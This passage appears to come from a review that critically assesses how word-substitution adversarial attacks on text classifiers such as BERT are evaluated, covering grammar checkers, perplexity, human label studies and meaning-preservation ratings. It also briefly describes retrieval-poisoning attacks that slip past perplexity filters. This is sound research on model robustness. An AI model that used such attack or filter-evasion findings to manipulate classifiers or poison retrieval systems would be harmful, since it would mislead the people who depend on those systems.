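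The same circularity appears in a more recent attack. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, consider an attacker who sees only the predicted class and can make few queries. Their program scores each candidate text by a weighted sum of four terms: its USE similarity to the original, the reduction in the share of changed words, whether LanguageTool finds more errors than before, and its perplexity according to GPT-2. (As printed, the formula adds a term that grows with perplexity, which would reward less fluent text, so the sign is presumably wrong.) They use the same four measures to compare LBA with four older attacks of this type, and LBA does best on all four measures. On AG's News, with 100 queries per text, they report that LBA increases grammatical errors by 0.74%, compared with 1.80% to 2.61% for the others. Its texts have a perplexity of 293, compared with 475 to 678.

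An attack that searches for low values of a measure ought to do well on that measure. LBA's search did not use GPT-4o's judgement, and its lead was much smaller by that standard. GPT-4o rated 15.5% of LBA's texts as "fully understood", compared with 9.7% to 13.7% of the other attacks' texts. LBA improved on the older attacks, but its low error count evidently doesn't mean its texts were easy to read.

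### LanguageTool and human readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) directly compared software with human readers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used nine attacks to edit reviews of up to 50 words and surveyed 378 people. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found errors in 17.7% of the adversarial texts. In 40.6% of cases, readers who saw an edited text next to its original said the edit had added grammatical errors.

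LanguageTool's figure is the share of texts with any error, whereas the readers' figure is the share with new errors. Every text with a new error contains an error, so if LanguageTool had agreed with the readers, its figure would have been at least 40.6%. Some of the gap may be because readers counted ill-chosen words that break no rule as grammatical errors. Native speakers reported new errors in 45.0% of texts and people with limited English in 31.7%, which is still well above LanguageTool's figure.

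Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that readers who saw adversarial texts alone found errors in 38.9% of them. That figure may instead be the share without errors, because the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, and "yes" meant that it had no errors. As reported, CLARE had the most texts with errors (53.8%) but the fewest with new errors (16.4%), while BERT-Attack had the fewest with errors (23.7%) but the most with new ones (55.4%). Readers also appeared to report fewer errors when an attack had changed more words, whereas LanguageTool found more.

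All of these results would make sense if 38.9% were the share of texts that readers considered grammatical. Readers and LanguageTool would then agree that more substitutions bring more errors. This is an inference from the pattern, and Dyrmishi and colleagues instead interpret the results as further evidence that people and checkers disagree about grammar. The 40.6% comes from a separate question that asked directly about new errors, so this uncertainty does not affect it.

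### Headlines, lower case and other unusual text

Checkers also have trouble with some original texts. The MR reviews are in lower case, with punctuation separated from the words, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that LanguageTool has difficulty parsing some of them. In "the philip glass soundtrack cd", for example, no capitals show that "philip glass" is a person. The 28.3% error rate on MR is therefore less reliable than the rates for ordinary text, and it could be too high or too low.

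AG's News contains headlines such as "EU to Lift U.S. Sanctions Jan. 1", which follow different rules from full sentences. Some items also contain remnants of web code, such as "#36;" in place of a dollar sign. Chiang and Lee's test used only 1,039 of the 7,600 items in the test set, those in which LanguageTool reported no errors. If they ran LanguageTool on the whole set, it flagged about 86% of the unedited news items. It found errors in only 17.7% of Dyrmishi and colleagues' edited reviews. An error rate from LanguageTool therefore means little without the rate for the unedited texts, and a filter that compares error totals has to detect the attack's errors among many that were already there.

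### Fluent text with a different meaning

A perfect grammar checker would still accept many invalid examples. TextFooler changed a review in which the film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" so that they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The grammar is correct, but the praise has become mockery and "motorbike" is out of place. Perplexity might catch "motorbike", but it would not catch a change from "good" to "bad". *SentAttack* (2026) replaces the rule-based checker with a GPT model that rates fluency from 1 to 5 and is instructed to ignore content and meaning.

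Attackers can also produce fluent text more easily now that they use language models to write whole passages. *Led to Mislead* (2026) describes an attack that adds text to documents to raise their search ranking. The altered documents have perplexities of 42 to 45, compared with 45.1 for the original collection. One version of the attack matches the originals' acceptability score of 0.8, while an older attack, Brittle-BERT, scores 0.2.

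*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested whether perplexity can detect documents that an attacker has planted in a collection used by a question-answering system. A random planted document had a higher perplexity than a random genuine one 54.8% of the time for one set of general questions, hardly better than guessing, and 76.0% of the time for another. For financial questions the figure was only 19.7%, because the planted documents were more predictable than the genuine ones (mean perplexity 11.4 against 20.1). A filter that rejected high-perplexity documents missed every planted document in the financial set. Rejecting low-perplexity documents instead would have removed sound financial documents too.

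## How did the authors of attacks test them on people?

Most papers that introduce an attack include a small test on people, because no automatic check can confirm that readers still see the original label. The researchers typically mixed edited texts with originals, had a few people classify them, and collected ratings of grammar, similarity or naturalness. They usually concluded that their examples had passed these tests, although their own results were more mixed.

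### What they asked and found

The table shows how often people gave texts the correct label. TextFooler's figures instead show how often the judges gave an edited text the same label they gave the original.

| Attack | People | Edited texts | Dataset | Correct label, originals | Correct label, edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 20 | 100 | IMDB | Not reported | 92.3% |
| TextFooler | 2 | 100 | MR | Not reported | 92% |
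| TextFooler | 2 | 100 | SNLI | Not reported | 85% |
| BAE, replacing words | 3 | 100 per dataset | Three sentiment datasets | 90.3–95.7% | 84.3–85.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 3 | 100 | IMDB | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack | 3 | 100 | MultiNLI | 90% | 70% |
| SememePSO | 3 per text | 200 | SST-2 | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| CLARE | 5 per pair | 300 | AG's News | Not reported | 68% |

Alzantot and colleagues also asked their volunteers to rate the similarity of 100 pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23. The researchers describe this as a small difference, but the middle of the scale is 2.5, so the average was only slightly on the similar side.

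The two judges for TextFooler were native English speakers with a university education who had passed a trial batch. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the grammar of the edited MR reviews 4.01 and that of the originals 4.22. For SNLI the scores were 4.27 and 4.50. They also rated each edited text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The MR examples they judged came from the attack on an LSTM, so the 92% does not describe the edits that brought BERT's accuracy down to 11.5%. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words to fool BERT and 14.9% to fool the LSTM.

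Garg and Ramakrishnan first had their annotators read 50 original texts to get used to the dataset. The annotators then rated each text from 1 ("sure adversarial sample") to 5 ("sure original sample"). On one dataset, the original texts averaged 4.26, those with BAE's replacements 3.91 and those with TextFooler's 3.17. They acknowledge that the gap between edited and original texts shows the attacks' limitations. A version of BAE that both replaces and inserts words got higher similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder than the version that only replaces them, but lower ratings from people.

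BERT-Attack's results for meaning are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues report an average semantic score of 3.7 for the edited MultiNLI texts and 3.9 for the originals. But an original compared with itself should get the top score, so the judges may have rated how much sense each text made on its own. If so, the small gap is weak evidence that the edits preserved the meaning. The share of texts that people labelled correctly also fell by 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences of an original pair share many words, and changing these makes the pair harder to judge. That may well be the reason, but if people can no longer tell how the sentences are related, the edit has not preserved the label in any useful sense.

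Li and colleagues, who developed CLARE, showed judges an original news item with the versions made by CLARE and TextFooler, and asked which was closer in meaning. The judges preferred CLARE's version 56% of the time and TextFooler's 16%, and were neutral otherwise. This comparison shows which attack preserves meaning better, but both versions could still have the wrong meaning. CLARE had no advantage when the judges labelled the texts. They labelled 68% of CLARE's texts correctly and 70% of TextFooler's.

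According to a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, Ren and colleagues tested PWWS by having six participants rate how suspicious the texts looked on a five-point scale. Zang and colleagues included a more informative test of PWWS in their evaluation of SememePSO. People gave the original label to 72.0% of the PWWS examples made against an LSTM and 66.5% of those made against BERT. For the genetic attack, the figures were 65.5% and 74.5%, far below the 92.3% in the table. However, the texts were different. SST-2 sentences average 17 words, so a single bad substitution leaves the reader with less context than in a longer IMDB review.

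Zang and colleagues also loosened the genetic attack's constraints to see what would happen. Its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of its examples that kept their label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two gives the share of attacked sentences for which the attack both fooled BERT and kept the label:

before: 0.662 × 0.745 ≈ 49%

after: 0.835 × 0.565 ≈ 47%

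The apparent 17-point gain therefore produced no additional valid examples. Against the LSTM, the same calculation gives a rise from 44% to 54%, about half the 23-point rise in the success rate.

### Tests by rivals

Researchers who introduce a new attack often test an older one alongside it. They have a motive to make the older attack look bad, but they tend to use the same procedure for both and to include the original texts. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's test, people correctly labelled 79% to 83% of TextFooler's examples and 90% to 96% of the originals.

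*AdvExpander* (2020), which introduced an attack that adds text, reports a similar test with 200 examples per dataset. On IMDB, the share of correct labels was 88.0% for originals and 84.0% for TextFooler. On pairs of Quora questions, judged for whether they mean the same, the shares were 85.0% and 71.5%. The paper attributes most of this drop to poor synonyms, such as replacing "mechanical" with "mechanised" in "mechanical engineer". Such a change may decide whether two questions mean the same, though a reader can ignore it in a film review.

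### How small were the studies?

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 15 papers that introduced attacks. Three had not tested their examples on people, and the number of participants was unavailable for two others. Eight of the remaining ten used between two and six people. The genetic attack used 20, and *TextBugger* (2018) used 297.

The survey also lists what each paper tested. Twelve tested whether people gave the right label, but only six of these also tested some aspect of naturalness, such as grammar or whether the text looked altered. (Dyrmishi and colleagues write that 12 studies considered naturalness, but in their table, 12 is the number that tested labels.) The table lists only TextFooler as having a question about meaning, but the genetic attack, BERT-Attack and CLARE papers also report ratings of similarity or meaning.

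The numbers of participants are not strictly comparable either. The figure of 297 for TextBugger includes everyone who took part, while the figures for SememePSO and CLARE are the number of answers per text. Those two studies used crowdworkers, so their total number of participants may be higher.

TextBugger's participants labelled 500 original and 500 edited texts as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic. Three people labelled each text, nobody could label more than 20 reviews, and the study collected 3,177 answers. Participants labelled 95.5% of the originals correctly, and the paper concludes that the edits did not affect their judgement. A study this large depends much less on the habits of two or three people. But TextBugger mostly relies on misspellings that a reader can correct, so its result is weak evidence about attacks that swap whole words.

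Small panels remained common. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) used three volunteers and 200 examples from each of two datasets. The volunteers gave the correct label to 77% of the edited news items and 84% of the MultiNLI pairs. The paper concludes from this that most of the examples are imperceptible to people, but correct labels don't show that, since a reader can notice a clumsy substitution and still label the text correctly. Some recent studies are much larger. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) recruited 120 participants for one round of its user study and 250 for another.

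### How precise is 92 out of 100?

Even if the judges made no mistakes, a different sample of 100 texts would have given a somewhat different result. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) ≈ 0.92 ± 0.053

or about 87% to 97%. This formula is inaccurate for shares close to 100%, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 85% to 96%. The result for TextFooler on MR is therefore compatible with edits that change the label in 4% of cases or in 15%. Narrowing the margin to two percentage points would take about 700 texts.

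The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of texts, not from the choice of judges. With only two judges, there is a serious possibility that another pair would have answered differently.

Comparing attacks with each other requires even larger samples. When Zang and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2, SememePSO's examples kept their label 5.5 percentage points more often than PWWS's, but the difference was not statistically significant with 200 examples per attack. Examples from all three attacks they tested did significantly worse than the originals.

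### What the originals would have scored

Without results for the original texts, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement an attack caused. Zang and colleagues' crowdworkers disagreed with the dataset's label for 10% of the unedited SST-2 sentences. The genetic attack's 92.3% could therefore mean that the edits did almost no harm, or that they lowered people's accuracy from, say, 99%.

CLARE's 68% is even harder to interpret because AG's News has four overlapping categories. A report on a software company's profits, for example, could be business or technology, so people may disagree with the dataset's labels even on the original items. If they would have matched the labels for 90% of the originals, the attack reduced agreement a lot, but if they would have matched 70%, it hardly reduced agreement at all.

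A baseline can create a problem when the same people see both versions of a text. Jin and colleagues shuffled originals and edited texts together, so a judge who recognised a review could repeat the earlier answer, which would raise the agreement. Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant edited texts and the originals of different texts. They showed both versions of a text together only in the last part of the questionnaire, after participants had labelled texts and looked for altered words.

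### Is it similar, or does it mean the same?

In a film review, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". A reader could reasonably call the two texts similar, because they differ by one word, but would probably say no if asked whether the change preserved the meaning.

Morris and colleagues argue that asking about similarity inflates the scores of word-substitution attacks. They point out that Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, offers a ready-made questionnaire with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", which favors these attacks. They instead asked people whether they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". The argument is persuasive, but they don't report asking the same people both questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

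They also showed the two texts side by side and highlighted the characters that differed. Without the highlighting, a reader could easily miss the one substitution that matters in a 200-word review. Highlighting suits a test of meaning better than a test of naturalness, because it draws attention to changes an ordinary reader might never notice.

Some evaluations combine two qualities in one rating. *BBAEG* (2021), which attacks classifiers of medical text, had two experts give a single "naturalness" score for both similarity of meaning and correct grammar. They gave TextFooler, another attack, an average of 3.78 on one dataset, but that score does not show whether they objected to the meaning or the grammar.

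Asking people to choose between "positive" and "negative" can also miss a change in the strength of sentiment. For example, a review that goes from enthusiastic to lukewarm is still positive. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) instead used a five-point sentiment scale, which can show such changes.

### Averages, votes and disagreement

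An average may not show how many examples failed. TextFooler's similarity score of 0.91 could come from 82 similar and 18 ambiguous texts, or from 91 similar and 9 dissimilar ones. No edit clearly changed the meaning in the first case, but nine did in the second. The genetic attack's 92.3% has the same problem because it is a share of all responses. The wrong answers could be concentrated on eight reviews that nearly everyone misread, or spread over the whole set.

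Majority votes have a different effect. Suppose that each of three people labels a text correctly 85% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right in

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 94%

of cases. So one study could report 85% and another 94% for the same texts and the same people, depending on whether they counted individual answers or votes. BERT-Attack's and SememePSO's results are based on votes, and the genetic attack's is not.

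Studies should also report how much their raters agreed, which Jin and colleagues do not do for their two judges. Morris and colleagues collected ten answers for each pair of texts on a five-point scale, and the most popular answer received an average of 5.09 votes, compared with about 3.8 if everyone had answered at random. People evidently often disagree about whether a change preserves the meaning, so an average from two judges could easily have been different with another two.

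### The errors TextFooler's authors found

Jin and colleagues examined their own failures and described three kinds, including replacements with the wrong sense and replacements that broke the grammar. In an example of the wrong sense, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" can both mean to give evidence, but "show" doesn't mean that here. In an example of broken grammar, "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", probably because "biking" can also be a noun.

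The third kind depends on the task. For example, replacing "kid" with "girl" matters more in entailment than in sentiment. This fits their own results, in which agreement on labels was lower for SNLI than for MR, and BERT-Attack's much larger losses on MultiNLI than on IMDB.

They suggested better filters for the grammatical errors but did not count how often any of the three kinds of error occurred. Morris and colleagues later counted the grammatical errors, and Chiang and Lee counted the wrong-sense synonyms.

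## Do readers agree that the meaning was preserved?

Several groups of researchers asked readers whether an edited text still meant the same as the original, and most attacks did badly. But the results for TextFooler vary widely. Readers in one study called 19% of its texts bad paraphrases, while another study estimated that 96% of its successful attacks change the meaning. Much of the difference comes from whether readers judged a whole text or a single changed word.

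### Ratings of whole texts

Morris and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples should receive an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. They drew 100 successful examples at random for each attack and dataset, and neither attack met that standard.

| Attack | Victim model | Dataset | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 3.41 |
| TextFooler | BERT | MR | 3.37 |
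| TextFooler | BERT | Yelp | 3.05 |
| Genetic attack | LSTM | IMDB | 2.70 |

TextFooler's three scores average 3.28, slightly above the scale's midpoint, which stands for "unsure." The genetic attack's score of 2.70 is below the midpoint, toward disagreement.

Morris and colleagues illustrate a change of meaning with a sentence about a film, in which TextFooler changed a "riveting" ride to a "baffling" one. BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and a reader who saw only the edited sentence might well agree with the new prediction.

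The average of 3.28 covers some harmless edits and some that ruin the sentence. Morris and colleagues also print ten randomly chosen attacks on MR, nine of which succeeded. One changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which is close to the original. Another called a story "pompous enough", instead of "powerful enough", to leave the screen sizzling. A third replaced "possession" with "property", although *Possession* was the film's title.

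The genetic attack's lower score is surprising because it requires each new word to be more similar to the one it replaces. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler benefited from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), but that filter, as published, blocked hardly any attacks. The search method does not seem to explain the difference either, since the average ratings were 4.06 and 4.11 when they ran both searches on MR under the same stricter constraints. The two attacks in the table also faced different victim models, which may have required different edits.

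Careless raters could have affected these averages. Morris and colleagues recruited experienced crowdworkers but did not include easy test questions to catch people who clicked at random. Random answers pull an average towards 3. If the true average for TextFooler were 4, a share r of random answers would produce

(1 − r) × 4 + r × 3 = 3.28, so r = 0.72

Nearly three quarters of the answers would have to be random to make an attack that met the standard appear to fail it. Random answers would also raise the genetic attack's 2.70 toward 3, making the attack look better than it was.

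Researchers can also check the ratings by having people compare a text with an exact copy of itself, because careless or tired readers may not give even that pair the top score. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) included such pairs in its similarity test. The paper suggests that the length of IMDB reviews makes it harder for workers to tell whether two reviews are identical.

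### Six attacks at similar strength

An attack that fools a classifier more often usually has to damage the texts more, so comparing the quality of a weak attack with that of a strong one is unfair. Xu and colleagues therefore tuned six attacks until each reduced a classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level. TextFooler uses only the classifier's output, while the other five also use its internal parameters. FGM, FGVM and DeepFool shift a text's word vectors and substitute the nearest real words. TYC does the same but one word at a time, and HotFlip calculates which replacement will increase the classifier's error most.

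The table shows results for an LSTM that classified 96.8% of short Yelp reviews correctly before the attacks. BLEU measures shared word sequences, and the USE score is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. For the three best attacks, crowdworkers compared 50 edited reviews per attack with the originals and said whether each was a good paraphrase ("yes", "somewhat yes" or "no"). Workers had to answer at least 80% of the control questions correctly.

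| Attack | Accuracy after | BLEU | USE score | Bad paraphrases, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | 19% |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | 81% |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | 91% |
| FGVM | 77.8% | 4.6 | −20.9 | Not tested |
| DeepFool | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 | Not tested |
| FGM | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 | Not tested |

HotFlip's results show that shared wording is a poor guide to shared meaning. A milder version of the attack, which could change only one word per review, had a BLEU score of 92.6, but readers still called 69% of its outputs bad paraphrases.

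The USE scores ranked the three attacks in the same order as the readers did, and Xu and colleagues consider them generally consistent with human judgement. The scores were less reliable for DeepFool, whose incoherent texts scored 61.7 in the milder test, nearly as high as HotFlip's 66.5.

Readers in Xu and colleagues' study called 74% of TextFooler's texts good paraphrases, a much better result than Morris and colleagues' ratings would suggest. With only 50 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%, but chance is probably not the main reason for the difference. Xu and colleagues let TextFooler change at most seven words. It lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 73.6%, so it succeeded on only about a quarter of the reviews the classifier had got right, compared with 93% in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The readers therefore saw mostly the easy cases, in which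 a few substitutions were enough.

### Ratings of single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues asked readers about one substitution at a time. The table gives their full results on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. For the ratings in context, readers saw an 11-word excerpt with the changed word highlighted.

| Attack | Average, words alone | Above 5 | Average, in context | Above 5 | Above 6 |
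|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

Showing readers the context helped BERT-Attack and BAE only very slightly, even though both attacks choose words to fit the context. For TextFooler, context lowered the average rating but raised the share above 6 from 7% to 12%. Readers probably recognised both good and bad substitutions more easily when they could see the sentence.

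In a trial run, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning about this to the word-pair questionnaire, along with test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers. In the questionnaire on substitutions in context, they rejected anyone who rated five substitutions in under a minute. They averaged ten ratings for each isolated pair but only five for each substitution in context.

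### From single words to whole attacks

The 24% for TextFooler is a share of word substitutions, and an attack usually makes several. To estimate the share of attacks that preserve the meaning, Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it would get an average reader rating above 5. If 24% of substitutions pass, independently of one another, the chance that all the substitutions in an attack pass falls quickly as the number of substitutions grows.

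| Words changed | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.24² ≈ 5.8% |
| 3 | 0.24³ ≈ 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.24⁵ ≈ 0.08% |

The estimate for the whole attack is an average of these chances, weighted by how often the attack changes each number of words:

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of substitutions that pass. Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of successful TextFooler attacks preserve meaning, with slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. From these results, they claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

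Other figures in the paper allow a rough check. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training data, 26% of its successful examples on Yelp and 11% on AG's News differed from the original by only one or two words. If all of these changed two words and no longer attack was valid, the valid share on Yelp would be 0.26 × 0.058, or 1.5%. If they all changed one word and every other attack changed only three, it would be

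0.26 × 0.24 + 0.74 × 0.014 ≈ 7.3%

The same calculation for AG's News gives a range of 0.6% to 3.9%, so an overall estimate of 4% is plausible. Most of that 4% must come from attacks that change a single word.

The estimates stay low even allowing for the small sample. With 24 passes out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for q is about 17% to 33%. Even if q were 33%, the more favorable of the two calculations would average only 9% across the two datasets. For BAE, the estimate could not exceed 3% at the observed pass rate, even if every attack changed only one word.

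### Is the estimate too generous or too harsh?

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that substitutions are not independent, since each one affects the next. They give two reasons for thinking their estimate is still more likely to be too high than too low.

One reason the estimate could easily be too low is that an attack's last substitution is usually milder than the others, because every attack except PWWS tries to keep the sentence similarity high when it makes that substitution. TextFooler, for instance, chooses the most similar version among those that flip the answer. Attacks that change only one word contribute most of the estimate, and their only substitution is also their last. If last substitutions pass 40% of the time, for example, then 40% of these one-word attacks are valid, not 24%.

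Hauser and colleagues' other reason for showing one change at a time is that readers who see several changes at once will probably be less willing to say the meaning is intact, even if each change is acceptable on its own. They did not test this assumption, and the ratings from Morris and colleagues do not support it. Morris and colleagues' readers saw all of TextFooler's changes together and gave ratings slightly above the middle of the scale, while Hauser and colleagues' readers gave ratings below the middle. The two studies used different raters and partly different datasets, so this is only weak evidence against the assumption.

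Good substitutions may also occur together, which Hauser and colleagues do not discuss. Some texts contain many words with close synonyms, while others are full of names and fixed expressions. Suppose that substitutions pass 44% of the time in half of the texts and 4% of the time in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the chance that three substitutions all pass becomes

(0.44³ + 0.04³) / 2 ≈ 4.3%

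or about three times the 1.4% in the table. The true share of valid attacks could therefore be several times the estimate without any change in how readers rate individual words.

### Does every word have to pass?

One bad substitution can reverse a text's meaning, which is a good reason to reject an attack that contains one. But a rating of 5 or below can also mean that a word is merely odd. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, "some clever bits" in a film review became "some clever smithereens". A reader would probably reject that substitution but still understand the rest of the review as before.

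Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had people judge whether whole texts kept their meaning. They attacked RoBERTa classifiers with TextFooler, using USE as the sentence filter, and showed five annotators up to 100 successful examples per dataset. The annotators were native speakers or had certified English at the highest level. They were told to ignore typos and grammatical errors and to rate from 1 to 4 how similar the original and adversarial texts were in meaning. A pair counted as similar if its average rating was at least 2.5.

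| Dataset | Attack success rate | Success rate if the meaning must be similar | Share of successes that readers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 96.4% | 41.5% | 43% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 39% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 27% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 8% |

The last column is the third column divided by the second. Herel and colleagues say in their abstract that up to 70% of examples should be discarded, but readers rejected 92% of the Yelp examples.

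The Yelp result is reasonably close to Hauser and colleagues' estimate of 4%, but the MR result is not. TextFooler changed 13.2% of the words in the MR reviews, or two to three words in a typical sentence of 20. If the changes were independent, each would have to pass 66% to 75% of the time for 43% of the texts to be acceptable, whereas Hauser and colleagues found a pass rate of 24%.

Part of the difference comes from the more lenient standard. Herel and colleagues counted the midpoint of the scale as a pass, and "similar meaning" is easier to accept than preserved meaning. Readers may also forgive a clumsy word when the rest of the text is clear, so multiplying the pass rates of individual words may overstate the damage. Either way, TextFooler preserved the meaning in fewer than half of the texts on every dataset.

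The choice of encoder made a large difference. Herel and colleagues replaced USE with an average of the vectors from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, some of it about sentiment. USE gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, while the new encoder gave them 0.63. With the new encoder as TextFooler's filter, readers accepted 69% of the successful examples on MR and 42% on Yelp, and the attack's success rate fell by only 7 percentage points on MR and 3 on Yelp.

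*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes competition attacks on misinformation classifiers, including CLARE and a combination of a synonym-substitution attack with TextFooler. The altered texts had average scores between 0.68 and 0.86 out of 1 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but in a manual evaluation only 11% preserved the meaning.

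Lewoniewski and colleagues examined a sample of individual changes themselves. About half introduced false information, for example by turning a professional athlete into a "professional maid", and about a quarter negated the original. Only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. The researchers argue that the complete texts still kept most of their meaning, because the average text had six sentences and a change often affected only one.

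Their argument helps explain the high automatic scores, since BLEURT's score for a long text was the average over its sentences. If five of six sentences are unchanged and score 1 while the sixth scores 0.2, the average is 0.87. But the argument does not account for the 11%, because the human evaluators judged each example as a whole. Whether one changed sentence matters also depends on the task. A long news article may show the same political bias after such a change, but in fact-checking, the changed sentence can be the claim itself. One of the attacks changed "Grease did not have a soundtrack" to "Grease did include a soundtrack", so evidence that refuted the original claim would support the new one.

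### What a changed meaning implies about the model

Hauser and colleagues conclude from their estimate that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding poor data to BERT, and that BERT is robust. The title of the conference version, *Bert is Robust! A Case Against Word Substitution-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2023), keeps the claim that BERT is robust but changes "synonym-based" to "word substitution-based", which describes the attacks better.

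The estimate supports the criticism that these attacks rarely preserve meaning, contrary to their designers' claims. It is weaker evidence that BERT is robust, because readers rated meaning and did not classify the texts. For example, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" in a news item. A reader could reasonably say that this changed the meaning, but if the item is still recognisably about the same topic, a classifier that assigns it to a different topic has made a mistake.

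## Do readers keep the original label, and do they notice the changes?

Researchers have to ask people to label the edited texts to find out whether an edit changed the correct label, because ratings of meaning do not show this. Some have also asked whether the texts look altered, which matters if the attacker has to get past human readers. The largest study to ask both questions is the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

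### A survey of 378 readers

The researchers ran nine word-substitution attacks against DistilBERT-based classifiers of IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews. The attacks were BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE, SememePSO, PWWS, TextFooler, two later variants of the genetic attack (FGA and IGA), and an early greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues. They produced 25,283 successful examples, and the researchers drew 3,168 of these for the survey.

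Of the study's 378 participants, 200 came from Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and 178 from LinkedIn and university networks. The group included 136 native or bilingual speakers of English and 59 people with only limited working proficiency.

Each participant first read five edited texts mixed with five originals, one at a time, and labelled each as positive or negative. They also answered questions about each text's grammar and clarity and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. In the second part, participants saw four more edited texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and had to pick out those words. In the third part, they compared the same four texts with their originals.

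The sample does not reflect what the attacks usually produce. To study the effect of larger edits, the researchers grouped the examples by the share of words changed, up to 40%, and drew from every group. Of the 192 answers about TextFooler's texts in the first part, 149 were about texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in an average MR review to fool BERT.

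### How many labels survived?

Participants gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the originals. In the third part, they rated whether the edit had preserved the meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes), and the last column of the table gives the average rating.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers called it computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
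| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants put 28.14% of adversarial examples in a different class from the original, and conclude that the edits changed how people understood those texts. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.22% of the unedited reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement.

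The share of texts that the attacks spoiled can still be larger than 17%, because a reader may give a spoiled text the original label by chance. Suppose that some edits reverse the sentiment and leave the rest of the texts as easy to label as the originals. Readers would give the original label to 88.8% of the intact texts and 11.2% of the reversed ones, so

share reversed = 0.169 / (0.888 − 0.112) ≈ 22%

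If the edits instead make a text so confusing that readers have to guess, they will be right half the time:

share reduced to guesswork = 0.169 / (0.888 − 0.5) ≈ 44%

The truth is probably a mixture, since attacks produce both kinds of text.

The average also combines very different results for different attacks. Readers gave the correct label to only 55.4% of the examples from BAE and the same share from CLARE, little better than chance. Garg and Ramakrishnan's three annotators had given the correct label to 84% to 85% of BAE's examples. One possible reason for the gap is that Dyrmishi and colleagues used the version of BAE in TextAttack, which has a looser similarity threshold than the original program.

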